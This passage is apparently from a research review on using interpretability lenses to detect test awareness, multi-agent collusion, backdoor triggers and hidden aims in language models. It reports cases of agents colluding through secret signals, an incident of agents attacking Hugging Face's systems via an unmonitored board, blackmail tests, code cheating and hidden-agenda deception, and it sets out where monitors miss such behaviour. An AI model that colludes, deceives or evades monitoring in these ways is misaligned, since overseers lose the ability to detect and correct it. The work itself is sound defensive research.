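The blackmail result suggests using the lens to detect when a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with a simple score:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

They compared the score with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) at about 94,000 positions in transcripts from Opus 4.6. The NLA method flagged 198 of these positions as unspoken test awareness. On a sample that included all 198, the score had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.853, where guessing scores 0.5.

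Even with this fairly high value, there would be many false alarms because the flagged positions are so rare. Suppose the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that raises an alarm on 5% of the unflagged positions would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. Over the full set, that means about 86 correct alarms and 4,700 false ones. Some of the alarms counted as false might be correct, because the NLA can be wrong.

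Donnelly and colleagues built a model that provides a more independent label of whether it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that add § to a reply whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep adding the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When told in the system prompt that the interaction was not a test, the model added the symbol to less than 1% of replies on each of 14 datasets, so the symbol depended on what the model believed about testing.

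They then tried to predict the symbol from the hidden state just before the model began to reason. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The table shows the AUC of the best detector of each type.

| Dataset | J-lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
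| EvalAwareBench (test awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (test awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens did best overall, but none of the detectors was reliable. The J-lens figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout. A scoring method based on Anthropic's had a median of only 0.531. On BBH, simply checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, which beat all three detectors.

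Two features of the experiment could make the lens look worse than it is. The model may recognize a test only while reasoning, in which case the earlier hidden state would contain nothing to detect. The symbol also appears mainly in response to exam-like formats. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, but in only 0.2% of replies in a set of scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave as an agent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a lens detects suspicion in a scenario like the blackmail test.

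### Detecting collusion between agents

Auditors also worry about groups of models that secretly work together. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an isolated test found an unmonitored message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had examples of this behaviour to train a probe on, so a method that needs no examples would have been useful.

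The experiments used a benchmark in which four agents work on a task together. In some runs, two agents have private instructions to work against it. Just before DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied, the J-lens showed a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents and for 33 of 100 agents with honest instructions in the same situations. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apology", separated the two groups better, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents.

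A false alarm rate of 33% would make the full word list impractical on its own. If 1% of 10,000 agents colluded, the list would flag 86 of the 100 colluders and 3,267 of the 9,900 honest agents, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. Using only the words of remorse would raise that share to about 15% but miss almost half of the colluders.

The hit rates may also be too high. Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from the colluders' own readouts, so the words fit this set of agents unusually well. The colluders had just read instructions to deceive the others, and a readout can't show whether a model is planning to follow such instructions or has merely understood them.

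There is stronger evidence that colluders use some of this content. In a card game, one agent secretly tells another whether the card count is negative, neutral or "hot". Swapping the "Negative" and "HOT" directions in the receiver made it read 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

To avoid a fixed word list, Molinari and Bettineschi compared pairs of agents. For each word, let z be its share of an agent's J-space component. The amount that agents i and j have in common is g_ij = √(z_i z_j), and the pair's score for the word is

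score = g_ij − (average g between either of these agents and each of the others),

with negative values set to zero. If "mislead" has shares of 0.04 and 0.09 in one pair and 0.01 in each of the other two agents, the pair has 0.06 in common. The average with the others is 0.025, so the score is 0.035. A word that the task brings to mind in all four agents equally scores zero.

The table shows the average AUC over four open models, with two other detectors for comparison.

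| Scenario | Probe trained on labelled examples | Pair comparison | Fixed list of collusion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same role | 0.993 | 0.921 | 0.745 |
| Secret signals in a card game | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 | 0.652 |

The pair comparison works well without labelled examples, but only when honest agents have similar jobs. A developer and a reviewer hold different concepts because their jobs differ, and two reviewers share concepts without colluding. The scenarios with different roles also provided only one observation per agent. Even with identical roles, the AUC was 0.781 after one round, compared with 0.921 after three.

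### Finding what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has the original version of a suspicious model can decode the difference between the two models' weights, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for their models with hidden behaviours. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each appeared in the weight differences across layers. For the model that brings up whales after a secret trigger, the best whale-related word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++ lens. In 11 of 12 settings, the J++ lens ranked a word that identifies the hidden behaviour in the top ten.

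These ranks measure how visible a known word is, so they don't show whether an auditor would recognize it. The rest of the whale model's top ten were words and fragments like "the", "for" and "who", which would make "whale" easy to notice, but other behaviours have less distinctive words. A comparison of the two models' output probabilities, which used no hidden states, also ranked a whale word first, so an auditor might not have needed a lens here.

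For each hidden behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers, which exposed a false detection. One model stopped refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, and refusal words ranked high in its weight differences. With one of the two training methods, these words ranked equally high in the control, which always refused, so they were evidence that the training had involved refusals but not that a trigger could switch them off.

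### What a lens misses, and how often

Some of these experiments give a miss rate, but each rate applies only to the word list and kind of model tested. Several of the most worrying cases have no measured rate.

| What the auditor wants to find | Evidence about misses | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion, just before a reply | No word from the list for 14 of 100 colluders | 14%, with words chosen from the same agents |
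| Behaviour added by fine-tuning | Not in the top ten in 1 of 12 settings | 8%, with the J++ lens |
| Unspoken test awareness | AUC between 0.516 and 0.821 | Depends on the threshold |
| A plan whose main concept has no single token | The J-lens shows fragments or nothing | None for plans |
| Misbehaviour that has become automatic | Some ordinary tasks bypass the word directions | None |
| Anything present only in early layers | Readouts are close to noise | None |

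Automatic misbehaviour is a particular concern because the readout may not show it. Sonnet 4.5 can end a line at the right width without any number appearing in its readout, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. They cannot predict which tasks will use the word directions. A direct test would be to train a model to misbehave and check whether the related words fade from the readout as training continues, even though the behaviour persists.

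Misses also depend on the prompt. The model that learned to cheat on code showed no deception words on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested it only in ordinary conversation would have found nothing, even with a lens that worked well on code.

### Words that sound worse than they are

An alarming word in the readout can describe something other than the model's plans. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared while the model was still reading the message. The words evidently described the dose, so a monitor that searched for them would flag the model for recognizing a risk to the user.

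Even words that refer to the model's own options are weak evidence of what it will do. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied in the blackmail test, its readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model had not written anything yet, so these words would have been the same in every unedited run of that prompt, and none of those runs led to blackmail. The words show that the model had represented a way to threaten the executive, but using them to predict blackmail would have produced a false alarm every time.

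Conflict words can be equally misleading. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, as if the model objected. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose.

Gurnee and colleagues say that readouts at some positions make no sense, even in the layers where the lens works, but they haven't measured how often this happens. The review predicts many false positives and calls for more data on them. An auditor could get a useful baseline by running a lens on a large sample of ordinary conversations, with the word list and threshold fixed in advance. This would also show which common words rank high regardless of the text.

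### Results that do not transfer between models

Auditors can't assume that a word list tested on one model will work on another. Molinari and Bettineschi applied the same 18 collusion words to four models in scenarios where every agent had the same role.

| Model | AUC of the fixed word list |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.984 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.746 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.395 |

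On Llama, the list was almost as good as a trained probe. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it did worse than guessing, so honest runs tended to look more suspicious than dishonest ones. The models all processed the same transcripts, so the difference can't come from what the agents wrote.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies. In the model with the secret aim, the logit lens missed "reward" and "bias" completely. But *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a much smaller gap in the open model Minerva-7B, where it looked for tokens that the model represents but suppresses in its answers. Between 61% and 94% depth, the J-lens found such tokens for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. Even in the first 35% of the network, the counts were 14 and 12.

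### When a clean readout is no reassurance

An automated audit by Gurnee and colleagues shows how easily an auditor can draw a false conclusion from a missing word. They had Opus 4.6 check 18 claims about what a model was thinking in six transcripts. For each token it asked about, Opus saw the top 25 J-lens words from one layer. A judge scored its answers out of ten, treating earlier conclusions from NLA descriptions as correct.

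The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with NLA descriptions on four of the six transcripts, but much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 instead of 10.0 on one and 6.0 instead of 9.9 on the other. In the second of these, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. According to the NLA descriptions, the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no words related to Russia that early, and the investigator concluded that no such representation existed.

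That conclusion went too far because it relied on 25 words from a single layer. The NLA's account might also be wrong, since such descriptions can contain invented details. To help settle which decoder was right, auditors could swap or remove the supposed Russian representation before "vodka" and check the language of the reply.

How much a clean readout should reassure an auditor depends on how often the lens misses things. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the lens raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. If the lens reveals 70% of hidden aims, a clean readout lowers the chance to

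(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6%.

If it reveals only 20% of them, the chance is still 9%. An auditor who doesn't know the miss rate for that kind of aim can't tell which figure is more accurate.

### Low running costs and limited trust

Low cost is a good reason to use a lens anyway. An ordinary transformer with L layers of width d performs about 24Ld² operations per token. Reading K of its layers with the J-lens, for a vocabulary of V tokens, adds

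extra cost = K(2d² + 2dV) / (24Ld²).

For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, applying a lens to one layer adds about 1.7% to the compute for each token, and applying it to 24 layers adds about 42%. Most of the added compute goes to scoring the whole vocabulary. Checking only 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 0.1%, because the auditor can compute a direction for each word in advance.

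Monitoring a fixed list of 1,000 words takes the least compute, but it is also the least likely to reveal something unexpected. Such a list might have included "fraud", but the prompt injection reading was valuable because it suggested an explanation that a reader hadn't considered. Full readouts can still suggest such explanations, but they produce far more text than a person can read. The top ten words at 25 layers for a 10,000-token transcript come to 2.5 million entries. The review suggests giving the top words to a language model, which could look for patterns across positions.

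Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to keep a model safe. In the review, Nanda expects the lens to be useful for raising hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability tool meets a higher standard.

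Given the evidence, it makes sense for auditors to use vocabulary-projection lenses to find leads but not to declare a model safe. A false lead wastes some of an auditor's time, and a good one can explain otherwise puzzling behaviour. To declare a model safe because no suspicious words appeared, auditors would need to know how often the lens misses harmful aims, and they don't know this for the aims they worry about most.

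### Combining decoders

Using several decoders can reduce misses if they fail in different cases. Suppose two decoders make independent errors, and each misses 30% of hidden aims and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless models. Investigating whenever either decoder flags a model cuts misses to 9% but increases false alarms to 19%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 1% but increases misses to 51%.

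Real decoders are unlikely to be so independent. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, the J-lens, the probe and the activation oracle all did little better than guessing on the Triggers dataset, so combining them might not help much there. According to the review, the J-lens and NLAs both depend on how a model represents words, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. Comparing weights, or changing the prompt and observing the model's behaviour, would provide more independent evidence.

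### Testing decoders on known aims

Testing a decoder on models with implanted aims is the most direct way to measure what it misses, because the researchers know what it should find. The controls used by Petrowitsch and colleagues would make such tests more informative. Comparison with a control trained on the same prompts without learning the bad behaviour shows whether a suspicious word comes from the behaviour or just from the subject of the training.

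The people running the decoder should not know the model's hidden aim. In the tests with "reward" and "bias", the researchers looked for words they already expected, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone who didn't know the aim would have picked them out. Blind auditors could instead receive a mixture of misaligned and harmless models and report which ones seem to have a hidden aim and what it is. Researchers would then be able to measure misses, false alarms and wrong explanations separately.

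### Training models to be easier to read

Developers can change the model instead of improving the decoder. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and pretended to find it. When the model reported on this work, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in its readouts.

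Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged, so the words were closely tied to the improvement. The link was weaker in a second test, where the system prompt told the model to pursue a hidden agenda. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for the related words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have depended on something other than those words.

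A more ambitious approach is to build a transformer from parts that people can read. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* replaces the usual units in the MLP with pairs of detectors, A and B, whose values range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The layer then computes

A × B, for "A and B", and A × (1 − B), for "A but not B".

If A detects an adjective with a value of 0.9 and B detects a comparison with a value of 0.8, "A and B" is 0.72 and "A but not B" is 0.18. A reader who knows what A and B respond to can follow this step without training a separate decoder.

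To make the detectors decisive, training penalizes values v near the middle of the range. But the penalty has a flaw, because

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the average value. A detector that is 1 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest has no penalty, and neither does one that is always 0. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by turning useful detectors into constants. Requiring each detector to vary by a minimum amount fixed this, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

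In the finished model, half of the channels that attention uses to carry information were clear, selective detectors, as were the 78% of MLP inputs mentioned earlier. In another version, a penalty on units that respond together gathered a concept spread over 562 units into a single one. But the abstract concepts in the middle layers remain hard to name, and "deception" or "a test" could easily be among them. Giving blind auditors such a model and a conventional one, both implanted with the same secret aim, would show whether the readable parts make the aim easier to find.
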